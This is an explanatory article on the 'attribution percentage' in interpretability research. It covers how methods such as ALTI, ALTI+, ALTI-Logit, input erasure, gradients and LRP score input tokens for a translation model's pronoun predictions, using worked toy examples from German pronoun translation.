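# Attribution percentage, the share of a model's prediction assigned to chosen inputs

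## What is an attribution percentage, and why was it introduced?

An attribution percentage is the share of a language model's prediction that an explanation method credits to a chosen part of the input. The method scores how much each piece of the input contributes to the prediction, and the attribution percentage is the chosen pieces' share of the total score. Mohammed and Niculae (2024) named the measure in *Analyzing Context Utilization of LLMs in Document-Level Translation*. They wanted to know whether translation models use the sentences before the one they are translating, which researchers usually test with pronouns.

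A German pronoun takes the grammatical gender of its antecedent, the noun it refers to. English "it" becomes *er* for a masculine noun, *sie* for a feminine one and *es* for a neuter one. Translating "It could get tangled in your hair" into German therefore requires knowing what "it" is. In the subtitles this sentence comes from, "it" is a bat. The German word for bat, *Fledermaus*, is feminine, so the translation has to begin with *Sie*. The antecedent is in the previous sentence, so a system that translates one sentence at a time cannot use it.

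Müller, Rios and colleagues collected 12,000 cases like this one from film and television subtitles, 4,000 for each German pronoun, for *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (2018). In 9,600 of them the antecedent lies outside the sentence. Their test set, ContraPro, has the model score translations rather than produce them. The model is given the correct German sentence and two copies, each with a wrong pronoun, and succeeds if it assigns the correct version the highest probability. Ordinary translation metrics would be little use here. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (Maka, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) explains that often only a few words in a sentence depend on context, so a metric computed over all the words hardly changes when one pronoun is wrong.

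Even so, a model can get the pronoun right by guessing. In the training data that Müller and colleagues used, "it" corresponded to *es* about 33% of the time, to *sie* 8% and to *er* 6%, so a model that reads one sentence at a time learns to favour *es*. Their simplest baseline got 85% of the *es* cases right, 31% of the *sie* cases and 17% of the *er* cases. Its accuracy rose from 38% when the antecedent was one sentence back to 67% when it was more than three back, although the model had not read any of the earlier sentences. The distant cases contained a larger share of *es* (331 out of 442).

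Large language models still guess at gender when they translate. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on English sentences in which "he" or "she" settles the gender of a profession in Italian. If the librarian in the sentence is "she", the translation needs *la bibliotecaria*; if "he", *il bibliotecario*. TowerInstruct, a model fine-tuned for translation, got 58.6% of single sentences right, but only 36.7% of pairs that differed only in the pronoun, where both translations had to be right. Llama 2, the general-purpose model on which TowerInstruct is built, got 48.9% of single sentences and 13.1% of pairs right. Some of the drop is expected, because each pair gives a model two chances to fail. But Llama 2 was right on 81% of the masculine cases and 23% of the feminine ones, which suggests that it mostly writes the masculine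 form whichever pronoun is used.

A correct pronoun is therefore weak evidence that the model used the antecedent. *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024) criticizes existing tests because accuracy doesn't show whether the model relied on the right supporting words. Researchers can address this by changing the input and observing the output, as with the Italian pairs, or by leaving the input alone and using the model's internal computation to work out which parts of the input the prediction came from. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (2026) combines the two approaches, running 1,582 such pairs and then disabling selected components inside the models. The attribution percentage can belong to either approach, depending on how the researcher obtains the scores.

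### What the model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates one token at a time. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one, appends it and repeats. A translation model does the same, with the source text included in its input. The choice between *er*, *sie* and *es* is therefore a single next-token prediction.

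A model gives each candidate token a raw number called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. If *sie*, *er* and *es* were the only candidates and had logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits affect the result. Logits therefore have no absolute scale, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out.

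The models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts:

- The attention block brings information from other positions in the text to the current one. If the word "bat" is to influence a pronoun twelve tokens later, its influence has to travel through attention blocks.
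- The feed-forward block, or MLP, processes the vector at each position separately.

Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream. After the last layer, the model computes each candidate's logit by multiplying the final vector by a set of weights belonging to that candidate. This last step is linear, so the logit of a sum is the sum of the logits of its parts. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, write the logit of a candidate token *w* accordingly:

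logit of *w* = (part from the starting vector) + (parts from all attention blocks) + (parts from all feed-forward blocks)

With a sum like this, we can track how much each part contributes to the prediction. If we can also divide each attention block's part among the tokens the block drew information from, we can explain the prediction in terms of the input.

Transformers for translation come in two designs. An encoder-decoder model has one stack of layers that processes the source text and a second that generates the translation using the first stack's output. A decoder-only model, the design of most large language models, has a single stack that processes the instruction, source and translation as one continuous text. The difference matters here mainly because it determines which scoring methods a researcher can use.

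### The scores and the ratio

An attribution score measures how much one input token contributed to one prediction, according to a particular method. The method matters because researchers compute the scores after the model makes its prediction, and they can do so in different ways. Some methods split up the logit, while others delete a token and measure how the prediction changes.

To study a pronoun, Mohammed and Niculae use force-decoding. They feed the model the correct German translation up to the pronoun, stop, and compute scores for the prediction of the pronoun itself. At that point the model's input consists of the source sentence, the German words before the pronoun, and the context, which in document translation means the preceding sentences and their translations. Call the set of all these input tokens X, and let S be whichever of them one is interested in, such as the tokens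 of the antecedent. If a_t is the score of token t, and no score is negative, the attribution percentage of S is

AP(S) = 100 × (sum of a_t over all t in S) / (sum of a_t over all t in X)

Take a toy input of five tokens, "A bat. It bites", counting the full stop as a token and leaving out the German side. The model is about to write the *Sie* that translates "It". Suppose some method has produced these scores, which are invented for the example:

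| Token | Score | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 5% |
| bat | 0.6 | 15% |
| . | 0.2 | 5% |
| It | 2.0 | 50% |
| bites | 1.0 | 25% |
| Total | 4.0 | 100% |

The antecedent "bat" has an attribution percentage of 0.6 / 4.0, or 15%. The whole context sentence, "A bat.", has 1.0 / 4.0, or 25%. The current sentence has the remaining 75%.

### What follows from the formula

The attribution percentage of the chosen inputs S is AP(S) = 100 × s / (s + r), where s is the sum of the scores of S and r is the sum of the scores of the rest of the input.

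Since neither s nor r can be negative, the percentage lies between 0 and 100. It is 0 when the tokens in S have no score at all and 100 when all the other tokens have none. If every score in the input is zero, the ratio is undefined. (Many methods do produce negative scores, for tokens that push against the prediction, and then these limits no longer hold.)

The percentages of non-overlapping subsets can be added together. In the example, 5% for "A", 15% for "bat" and 5% for the full stop give 25% for the context. For one German model in their February 2024 paper, Mohammed and Niculae report 78.09% for the context and 21.91% for the current sentence, which total 100%. An antecedent inside the context can never have a larger percentage than the context itself, however well the model identifies it.

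Multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the percentages unchanged, because the number cancels. Scores of 2, 6, 2, 20 and 10 would give the same figures in the last column of the table. Adding the same number to every score does change the percentages. With 1 added to each, "bat" has 1.6 out of 9.0, and its percentage rises from 15% to 17.8%. The scores can therefore be in any unit, but they need a meaningful zero.

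Attribution percentages mislead most easily because each one depends on the scores of all the inputs. The rest of the input always has 100 − AP(S), so a rise for S is a fall for everything else, and the percentage alone does not show whose scores changed. Suppose the score of "It" drops from 2.0 to 1.0 while the other scores stay the same. The total is now 3.0, and the percentage of "bat" rises from 15% to 20% although its own score is unchanged. A token's percentage can rise even while its score falls. If, from the original scores, "bat" is halved to 0.3 and all the others shrink to a quarter, "bat" has 0.3 out of 1.15, about 26%. Doubling its original score to 1.2 and leaving the others alone gives the same 26%. Someone who saw only the percentages could not tell these two cases apart, though "bat" contributes four times as much in the second.

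An earlier measure of the same kind makes this competition explicit. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, divided each prediction between the source sentence and the part of the translation already written, so that the two shares sum to 1. They found that the source's share falls as the translation grows longer, and noted that this is equivalent to a rising share for the translation so far. For the first word, the source's share is 1 by definition because nothing has been written yet, so that value is not a finding about the model.

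The percentage also doesn't measure the absolute size of an effect. Suppose the scores in the table are amounts added to the logit of *sie*. The 0.6 from "bat" then multiplies the odds of *sie* against any other pronoun by e to the power 0.6, or about 1.8, which could well decide which pronoun the model predicts. If all five scores were divided by 100, "bat" would contribute 0.006 and multiply the odds by only 1.006, but its attribution percentage would still be 15%. Voita and colleagues discard size in the same way. Their scores add up to the logit of the model's top candidate, but they then treat that total as 1 and work with relative contributions.

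This loss is partly deliberate. Voita and colleagues wanted proportions of influence and considered it a merit of their method that it supplied them. A proportion is a natural way to describe how a model divides its reliance between two parts of the input. It doesn't show whether the antecedent made any difference to the pronoun, because taking the ratio removes the number that would help to answer that question.

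### Where the name comes from

Mohammed and Niculae computed such percentages before they had a name for them. In the February 2024 paper, they trained small encoder-decoder models on TED talk transcripts and tested them on the ContraPro cases whose antecedent lies one to five sentences back. They scored the input with ALTI+, a method from *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) that covers both the source text and the translation so far. ALTI+ estimates how tokens mix in each layer and multiplies the estimates across layers. They summed the scores of the antecedent's words in English and in German, divided by the total for the whole input, and reported the result as a percentage of attribution. The paper describes this calculation in one sentence, without a formula.

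The formula came with the move to large language models. In an October 2024 preprint, Mohammed and Niculae studied decoder-only models such as Llama 2 and TowerInstruct, and replaced ALTI+ with two other methods. ALTI-Logit traces contributions to the logit back to the input tokens, while input erasure removes tokens and measures the change in the prediction. They used two methods because explanation methods often disagree. With more than one source of scores, it made sense to define the ratio separately from any of them, and the preprint does so in a numbered equation under the name "attribution percentage". The study appeared in June 2025 as *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* in the proceedings of MT Summit XX, a machine translation conference in Geneva. By then it covered nine large language models and two encoder-decoder baselines.

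The February and October papers use the same ratio but apply it to different scores. If an antecedent gets 3% under ALTI+ and 3% under ALTI-Logit, those figures are shares of different totals, and the formula doesn't make them comparable.

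## How are the token scores computed inside a transformer?

ALTI+ divides up the vector from which the model predicts its next word, while ALTI-Logit divides up the logit of one particular word, such as *sie*, so they give shares of different totals. Input erasure runs the model again without a token and records how the prediction changes, rather than dividing up a total.

Both ALTI methods start by splitting each attention block's output among the tokens that the block read.

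### Splitting an attention block by token

An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. To update the vector at position i, each head computes an attention weight for every token j that position i can attend to. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The head multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix, scales the result by the token's weight and adds up the scaled vectors. The block then multiplies each head's total by another learned matrix and adds the results.

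Attention weights are not enough to serve as attribution scores, because they only show how much a head scales each vector. A head can put most of its weight on a token whose vector is close to zero, in which case it moves hardly any information. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* describes a case of this in translation models, which attend to the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence marker of the source. These tokens carry little information, so attending to them lets information from the translation so far pass through.

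Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, introduced ALTI, which scores the vectors themselves. For a given input the attention weights are just numbers, and everything else a head does to the tokens' vectors is multiplication and addition. So the block's output is a sum with one vector per token:

y_i = T_i(x_1) + T_i(x_2) + … + T_i(x_n) + constant

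Here x_j is the vector at position j before the block, y_i is the vector at position i after it, and T_i(x_j) is what token j contributed to y_i. The block adds its result to x_i, and T_i(x_i) includes x_i itself. The constant comes from learned biases, which are numbers the model adds whatever the input is, and it is not assigned to any token.

Transformers rescale their vectors by subtracting the mean of the entries and dividing by their standard deviation, a step called layer normalization. The standard deviation depends on all the tokens at once, so it can't be divided among them. ALTI simplifies the problem by treating the standard deviation as a constant, fixed at its value for the actual input, as it does with the attention weights. The pieces still add up to the correct output for this input, but a token gets no credit for its effect on the attention weights or the standard deviation.

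### ALTI turns vectors into shares

ALTI stands for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. To get a percentage from the sum above, we turn each vector T_i(x_j) into a single number. Earlier work by Kobayashi and colleagues used the vector's length. Ferrando and colleagues object that length ignores direction, so a long vector gets a high score even if it points away from the output. They also object that in many models a few entries are extremely large, and these dominate the usual measure of length because it squares every entry.

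ALTI instead measures how close each token's vector is to the output. It uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries:

d_ij = ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖

c_ij = max(0, ‖y_i‖ − d_ij) / (sum of max(0, ‖y_i‖ − d_ik) over all tokens k)

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and c_ij is token j's share of the new vector at position i. Since ‖y_i‖ is the distance from the output y_i to the zero vector, a token gets a share only if its vector is closer to y_i than the zero vector is.

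In a simplified example, three tokens have two-entry vectors that add up to the output (4, 1). Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. The size of the output is 4 + 1 = 5.

| Token | Vector | Distance from (4, 1) | 5 minus distance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bat | (3, 1) | 1 | 4 | 67% |
| It | (1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 33% |
| . | (0, −1) | 6 | −1, counted as 0 | 0% |

The full stop did affect the output, by pulling its second entry down from 2 to 1, but ALTI gives it nothing.

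Repeating this for every position gives a matrix of shares for the layer, C. Each row corresponds to one position and sums to 1.

One layer is not enough, because after the first layer the vector at "bat" no longer represents only "bat". Suppose it is now 90% "bat" and 10% "It", while the vector at "It" is 30% "bat" and 70% "It". In the second layer, the new vector at "It" takes 40% from the position of "bat" and 60% from its own position. "Bat" gets there by two routes: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 through its own position and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 through the position of "It". Its share is therefore 54%. Multiplying the layers' matrices does this sum for every pair of tokens and every route:

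R = C(last layer) × … × C(layer 2) × C(layer 1)

The multiplication assumes that a layer takes information from a vector in the same proportions as the vector contains it. A head might take only the 10% of the "bat" vector that came from "It", but ALTI would still attribute 90% of what the head took to "bat".

Estimates of how much mixing there is vary between studies. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* applied ALTI to the encoder of a German–English model and found that 41% of the final vector at a position came from the token at that position. The figure was above 47% for a multilingual model with twice as many layers. Brunner and colleagues had used gradients on a different model and estimated around 10%.

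The rows of R also sum to 1, so with ALTI the denominator of the attribution percentage is always 1. AP(S) is therefore the sum of the entries for S in the row for the position used for the prediction. To explain how BERT, a language model from 2018, classified film reviews, Ferrando and colleagues used the row for the marker at the start of the text, whose final vector is the classifier's input. To explain how BERT filled in a missing verb, they used the row for the gap.

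This calculation never uses the weights that turn the final vector into logits. ALTI describes how that vector was formed, and the vector is the same whichever word we ask about. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that such methods are typically not tied to a specific prediction, and they leave ALTI out of their comparison partly for this reason. The same applies to ALTI+. In force-decoding, the German text before the pronoun is fixed, so ALTI+ gives the antecedent the same percentage for *er*, *sie* and *es*, even if the model strongly prefers the wrong pronoun.

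### ALTI+ adds the translation so far

Each decoder layer in an encoder-decoder model has a self-attention block, which processes the translation so far, followed by a cross-attention block, which brings in the encoder's output. The next-word prediction depends on both, so ALTI+ has to combine their contributions.

ALTI+ starts with cross-attention, whose output is again a sum of vectors, one for each encoder position and one carried over from the output of the self-attention block. ALTI's distance formula gives each vector a share. ALTI+ then divides the self-attention block's share among the German tokens in proportion to the shares the same formula gives them in self-attention. If cross-attention assigns 70% to the encoder and 30% to the self-attention output, and self-attention is two parts *Eine* to one part *Fledermaus*, then *Eine* gets 20% and *Fledermaus* 10% in that layer.

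The encoder's vectors are themselves mixtures of source tokens. ALTI+ therefore multiplies the cross-attention shares by the encoder's matrix R, which converts shares of encoder positions into shares of source tokens. Finally it works up through the decoder:

source shares after layer l = (shares of the decoder positions in layer l) × (source shares after layer l − 1) + (source shares that arrive through cross-attention in layer l)

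Source information can thus reach a decoder layer directly, through that layer's cross-attention, or indirectly, through decoder vectors that already contain it from lower layers. Suppose a model with two decoder layers is predicting the first word of a translation, so the only German token so far is the start marker. The first layer takes 70% from the source and 30% from the marker. The second takes 60% from the source and 40% from the first layer's output. The source's share is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%, and the marker's is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%.

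The German tokens' total share is the product of the shares that each decoder layer takes from the German side, because every layer brings in new source information but no new German information. If each of six decoder layers took 70% from the German side, the German tokens would together get 0.7 to the power 6, or about 12%. When an antecedent occurs in both languages, its two occurrences can therefore get very different scores because of the order of the blocks.

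Mohammed and Niculae could apply ALTI+ unchanged to their single-encoder models, which read the context and the current sentence as one source text. They also had a model with three separate encoders, for the source context, the current sentence and the German context. No information passes between these encoders, so they put the three encoder matrices on the diagonal of one large matrix and filled the rest with zeros. "Bat" then has no share in the encoder's vector for "It" and can contribute to the predicted pronoun only if the decoder attends to the context directly.

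### ALTI-Logit follows the logit of one word

A decoder-only model has no separate source, so ordinary ALTI would do for tracing the mixture. ALTI-Logit adds the missing connection to a particular word. It starts from the formula for the logit in the previous section. Ferrando and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, split each attention block's part by token. If U_w is the list of weights belonging to candidate w, and t is the position from which the model predicts, then

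change to the logit of w from position j = T_t(x_j) · U_w

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The vectors T_t(x_j) are almost the same as before. Most current language models normalize vectors before the attention block instead of after it, so the vector already at position t stays outside the sum.

Multiplying by U_w makes the scores depend on the word. If the weights are (0, 1) for *sie* and (1, 0) for *er*, then using the three vectors from the table, "bat" adds 1 to the logit of *sie*, "It" adds 1 and the full stop subtracts 1. For *er*, the changes are 3, 1 and 0. ALTI gives "bat" 67% in both cases, while ALTI-Logit gives it a score of 3 for *er* and 1 for *sie*.

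The changes belong to positions, though, and a position in a higher layer holds a mixture of tokens. The simplest option is to ignore this and credit everything at a position to the token there. Ferrando and colleagues call the resulting scores the Logit explanation. ALTI-Logit instead divides each change by using M, the product of the ALTI matrices for all the layers below:

change to the logit of w from input token s = sum over positions j of (change from position j) × (share of s in the vector at j)

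The paper's example has a model about to predict "time" and asks how much the word "upon" contributed. In one layer, the vector at position 2 adds 10 to the logit of "time" and the vector at position 3 adds 4. "Upon" makes up half of the vector at position 2 and a quarter of the vector at position 3. It therefore contributes

10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 5 + 1 = 6 logits

The other tokens share the remaining 8 of the layer's 14. The ALTI-Logit score for "upon" is the sum of its contributions from every layer. These scores can be negative, and they cover only the attention blocks' part of the logit, because ALTI-Logit doesn't divide the feed-forward parts among the tokens.

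Since a block's output is also a sum over heads, the same calculation can show which heads moved the logit. Given "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", a model should continue with "Evelyn". In the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, Ferrando and colleagues found large contributions from the correct name in layers 10 and 11. The name raises its own logit through some heads in these layers and lowers it through others. These opposing effects partly cancel when they are added into the token's single score, so the score doesn't show them separately.

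### Input erasure reruns the model

Input erasure needs no account of what happens inside the model:

score of token s = (output with the whole input) − (output without s)

The output can be the word's probability or its logit. If the model gives *sie* a probability of 0.60 with "bat" in the input and 0.45 without it, "bat" scores 0.15. A token has a negative score if *sie* becomes more likely without it.

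Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, remove a token by replacing its vector with zeros, which keeps the other tokens in their places. Deleting the token from the text instead moves all the later tokens forward by one position. Either way, the model gets an input that may be unlike anything in its training data.

Erasure scores also don't have to add up to the prediction. Suppose *sie* has a probability of 0.60, and removing either "bat" or "It" alone lowers it to 0.20. Each token then scores 0.40, for a total of 0.80, which is more than the original 0.60. If the other tokens score 0, the attribution percentage of "bat" is 50%. This is its share of the summed effects of single deletions, so it doesn't mean that half of the probability came from "bat".

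### Gradients and relevance propagation

Gradient methods measure how a logit would change if a token's vector changed very slightly. The gradient of the logit has one number for each entry of the vector, showing how fast the logit rises as that entry grows. Software for training neural networks already computes gradients by working backwards through the model from the output, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every token.

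There are two common ways to turn a token's gradient into a score. The gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which shows how sensitive the output is to the token. Gradient × input multiplies each entry by the corresponding entry of the token's vector and adds up the results, which shows how much of the output the token accounts for. For example, if a model's output is 2a + 5b, with inputs a = 3 and b = 0.1, the gradients are 2 and 5, so b matters more by the gradient norm. Gradient × input gives 2 × 3 = 6 for a and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for b, which add up to the output of 6.5, so a matters far more by this measure.

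That last statement holds only for linear functions like this one. A transformer is not linear, so its gradient × input scores need not add up to the logit. In deep networks, gradients can also vary erratically between nearby inputs. Integrated gradients reduces this noise by averaging gradients at many points between a neutral baseline and the actual input. Ferrando and colleagues used 100 points when they compared it with ALTI, and each point requires its own gradient.

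Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also works backwards, but it passes down shares of the output instead of gradients. Its inventors wanted to know which pixels led an image classifier to its answer, as *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) recounts. LRP starts with the logit as the total "relevance" and hands it down one layer at a time, ideally without changing the total, until it reaches the input. A neuron, one entry of a layer's vector, splits its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

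relevance passed from neuron j to input i = (contribution of i to j) / (total value of j) × (relevance of j)

Suppose a neuron has the value 10, of which one input contributed 6, another 2 and a bias 2. If the neuron's relevance is 5, the inputs get 3 and 1, and the bias gets the remaining 1. Because of such biases, the token scores can add up to less than the logit. Feed-forward blocks also apply a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately. Since this function has one input and one output, LRP passes all the relevance from the output to the input. LRP can therefore trace relevance through the feed-forward blocks, where ALTI-Logit stops.

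Attention is harder because a head multiplies the attention weights by the tokens' vectors, and both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalization as the main reasons simple gradient methods give unreliable explanations. It extends LRP to transformers by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization as constants, the same simplification that ALTI makes.

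*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits relevance equally between a token's vector and the attention weight that multiplies it, instead of holding the weight constant. It then traces the weight's half back to the vectors that produced the weight. Suppose a head at "It" attends to "bat" because "bat" is a noun. With constant weights, all the relevance that flows through this connection goes to the vector at "bat". In AttnLRP, some of it goes to the vector at "It", because the head would not have attended to "bat" without that vector. The two versions of LRP can therefore give "bat" different percentages of the same logit.

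To trace the weights back, AttnLRP has to get through the softmax function, which turns a head's raw scores into attention weights. It uses this rule:

relevance of raw score i = x_i × (R_i − s_i × sum of all R)

where x_i is the raw score, s_i the attention weight that comes out, and R_i that weight's relevance. Take two tokens with raw scores of 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and suppose that the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none. The first raw score then gets 1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.27, and the second gets 0. The other 0.73 reaches no token. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by pointing out that softmax produces weights even if all the raw scores are zero. With two tokens, each would get 0.5. Part of the output therefore works like a bias, and they let it absorb relevance as other biases do.

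Relevance can also be lost at the positional encoding, which supplies information about the order of the tokens. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore this encoding, so they don't preserve the total relevance. Attribution percentages always add up to 100 over the whole input, so they don't show how much of the logit failed to reach the tokens.

Researchers can compute LRP as a modified form of gradient × input. They treat certain quantities as constants so that the model becomes linear for the given input, because gradient × input correctly divides up the output of a linear function. *HiLRP* (2026) does this for image models by holding the attention weights and the denominators of the normalization steps constant, running the backward pass, and multiplying the gradients by the inputs. Arras and colleagues proved that both LRP and AttnLRP can be computed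 this way. Their version of AttnLRP ran nearly twice as fast as the original software on BERT and about 1.6 times as fast on a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the record of operations that the software keeps for computing gradients, so researchers don't have to adapt LRP to each new model design.

### What the methods cost

For one prediction, Arras and colleagues count two forward passes for ALTI-Logit and one forward and one backward pass for LRP, AttnLRP and gradient scores. These costs don't depend on how many tokens get a score. Input erasure is different:

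| Method | What the scores describe | Runs of the model per prediction | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI, ALTI+ | Make-up of the final vector | One forward pass, then matrix calculations | Weights and internal vectors |
| ALTI-Logit | Attention blocks' part of the logit | Two forward passes | Weights and internal vectors |
| LRP, AttnLRP | The logit | One forward and one backward pass | Weights and internal vectors |
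| Gradient norm, gradient × input | The logit's response to small changes | One forward and one backward pass | Weights and internal vectors |
| Input erasure | Effect of removing each token | One forward pass, plus one per token | Probability or logit of the word |

With an input of 300 tokens, erasure takes 301 forward passes for a single pronoun. Measuring the effect of "bat" alone would take only two, one with the word and one without. The attribution percentage requires the others because its denominator contains the scores of all the tokens, so the researcher has to remove each one in turn.

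Achtibat and colleagues consider methods like input erasure economically infeasible for large models, but Mohammed and Niculae used input erasure on models such as Llama 2 in their October 2024 preprint.

A backward pass can also be too slow for some purposes. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) aims to show which parts of an image a model draws on at each step of a long chain of reasoning, while the model is still writing. The paper calls AttnLRP computationally demanding because it needs a backward pass, though more faithful than methods that need only a forward pass.

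Limited access to models restricts researchers more than cost does. All of these methods except erasure need the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their leading models. Mohammed and Niculae could therefore study only open models. Erasure would work through a company's online service if the service returned the probability of a word the researcher chooses, but not if it returned only text.

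### Contrastive scores

Even a method that divides the logit of *sie* perfectly may not explain the choice of gender. The logit has to be high for the model to choose *sie* over *er*, but also over words like *Hund* or *gestern*. Part of it therefore comes from evidence that a pronoun should come next, and only the rest comes from evidence about which pronoun.

The example from the previous section shows how large the difference can be. Here are its scores for *sie* again, together with invented scores for *er*:

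| Token | Logit of *sie* | Logit of *er* | Difference | Share of the logit of *sie* | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 5% | 0% |
| bat | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 15% | 83% |
| . | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 5% | 0% |
| It | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 17% |
| bites | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 25% | 0% |
| Total | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 100% | 100% |

"It" accounts for half of the logit of *sie* because it is strong evidence for a pronoun. But it supports *er* almost as much, so it contributes little to the difference between their logits. "Bat" accounts for most of that difference (83%). If "It" added another 18 to both logits, the share of "bat" in the logit of *sie* would fall from 15% to 2.7%, even though its share of the difference and the odds of *sie* against *er* would stay the same.

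Yin and Neubig proposed attributing the difference between the model's score for the word it predicted, which they call the target, and its score for a comparison word, which they call the foil. In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing" but doesn't explain why the verb is "barking". "Dog" counts in favour of "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" does when the foil is "walking".

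For most methods, the contrastive score of a token is its score for the target minus its score for the foil. With erasure, for example, if removing "bat" lowers the probability of *sie* from 0.60 to 0.45 and raises that of *er* from 0.20 to 0.30, the contrastive score of "bat" is 0.15 − (−0.10) = 0.25. The gradient norm is an exception because two gradients of the same size can point in opposite directions, so one has to subtract the gradients before taking absolute values. ALTI and ALTI+ have no contrastive form because they give each token the same score for every candidate word, which makes the difference always zero.

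Yin and Neubig tested this with pairs of sentences in which changing one word makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" explains why the model should prefer "themselves" to "herself", so a good explanation should give it a high score. Across 12 kinds of sentence and two models, contrastive scores matched the expected evidence better than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores didn't always beat random numbers. The improvement also tended to be larger when the evidence was further from the predicted word, which suggests contrastive scores may help with antecedents in earlier sentences. In a second experiment, people who saw contrastive explanations were better at guessing which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The grammar test assumes that the models use the same evidence as a grammarian would, so a poor result could be due to the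 model rather than the method.

Ferrando and colleagues used the same kind of test for ALTI-Logit. In "A report about the Impressionists has", the contrastive version traces the preference for "has" over "have" to "report", the verb's singular subject, despite the plural noun in between. They also compared cases where GPT-2 preferred the right word with cases where it preferred the wrong one, and found that mistakes were considerably more likely when the expected evidence added little to the logit difference. This result depends on how many logits the evidence contributed, which is lost when the scores are converted to percentages.

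A contrastive percentage also depends on the foil. *Sie* has at least two sensible foils, *er* and *es*, and they can give different percentages. In the training data of Müller and colleagues, "it" corresponded to *es* four times as often as to *sie*. With *es* as the foil, the word "It" would therefore probably count against *sie* and have a negative score.

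## What happens to the percentage when scores are made non-negative and added over layers?

When an antecedent counts against the pronoun that the model is about to write, ALTI-Logit and input erasure give the antecedent a negative score. Mohammed and Niculae define the attribution percentage only for "non-negative" scores, yet they compute it with both methods. They may have set negative scores to zero, dropped the minus signs, or left the negative scores in. They don't specify which in their October 2024 preprint, and neither the preprint nor the paper's conference page links to any code.

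The percentages in their February 2024 paper don't have this problem, because ALTI+ can't produce negative scores. ALTI-Logit and erasure can, so the researcher has to choose how to handle them, and that choice can change the percentage from −60% to 27%.

### Net, positive and absolute shares

Suppose four tokens have scores of +5, −3, +2 and +1. There are three obvious ways to turn them into percentages:

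- The net share keeps the signs and divides by the sum of the scores, which is 5.
- The positive share counts negative scores as zero and divides by the sum of the rest, which is 8.
- The absolute share drops the minus signs and divides by the sum of the sizes, which is 11.

| Score | Net share | Positive share | Absolute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 100% | 62.5% | 45.5% |
| −3 | −60% | 0% | 27.3% |
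| +2 | 40% | 25% | 18.2% |
| +1 | 20% | 12.5% | 9.1% |

The net share is the fraction of the final total that a token supplied. The token at +5 has a net share of 100% because its score happens to equal the total. The other three tokens also affected the prediction, but their scores add up to zero.

The positive share is the fraction of the support for a word that came from a given token. The absolute share is that token's fraction of all influence on the word, whether for or against it.

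Suppose a researcher force-decodes the correct pronoun *Sie*, and the token that scored −3 is its antecedent, "bat". The antecedent made the correct pronoun less likely, as its net share of −60% shows. Its positive share of 0% would be the same if the model had ignored "bat", and its absolute share of 27.3% would be the same if "bat" had scored +3 and made the pronoun more likely. A researcher who looked only at absolute shares would count this case as successful use of the context.

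The three versions differ only because of opposing scores. Call the net total N and the combined size of the negative scores O. The denominators are then

net: N  positive: N + O  absolute: N + 2O

In the example, N is 5 and O is 3. All three versions agree when O is zero. If a paper reports the ratio of O to N for a prediction, a reader can convert a supporting token's share from one version to another. Here O is 0.6 times N, so a net share of 40% is a positive share of 40/1.6 = 25% and an absolute share of 40/2.2 = 18.2%.

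The absolute share of a group of tokens also depends on whether the researcher makes the scores non-negative before or after adding them. Suppose the tokens at +5 and −3 are two pieces of one long German noun. If we take the absolute value of each piece before adding, the noun's absolute share is 8/11, or 73%. If we add the pieces first, the noun scores +2 and its absolute share is 2/5, or 40%.
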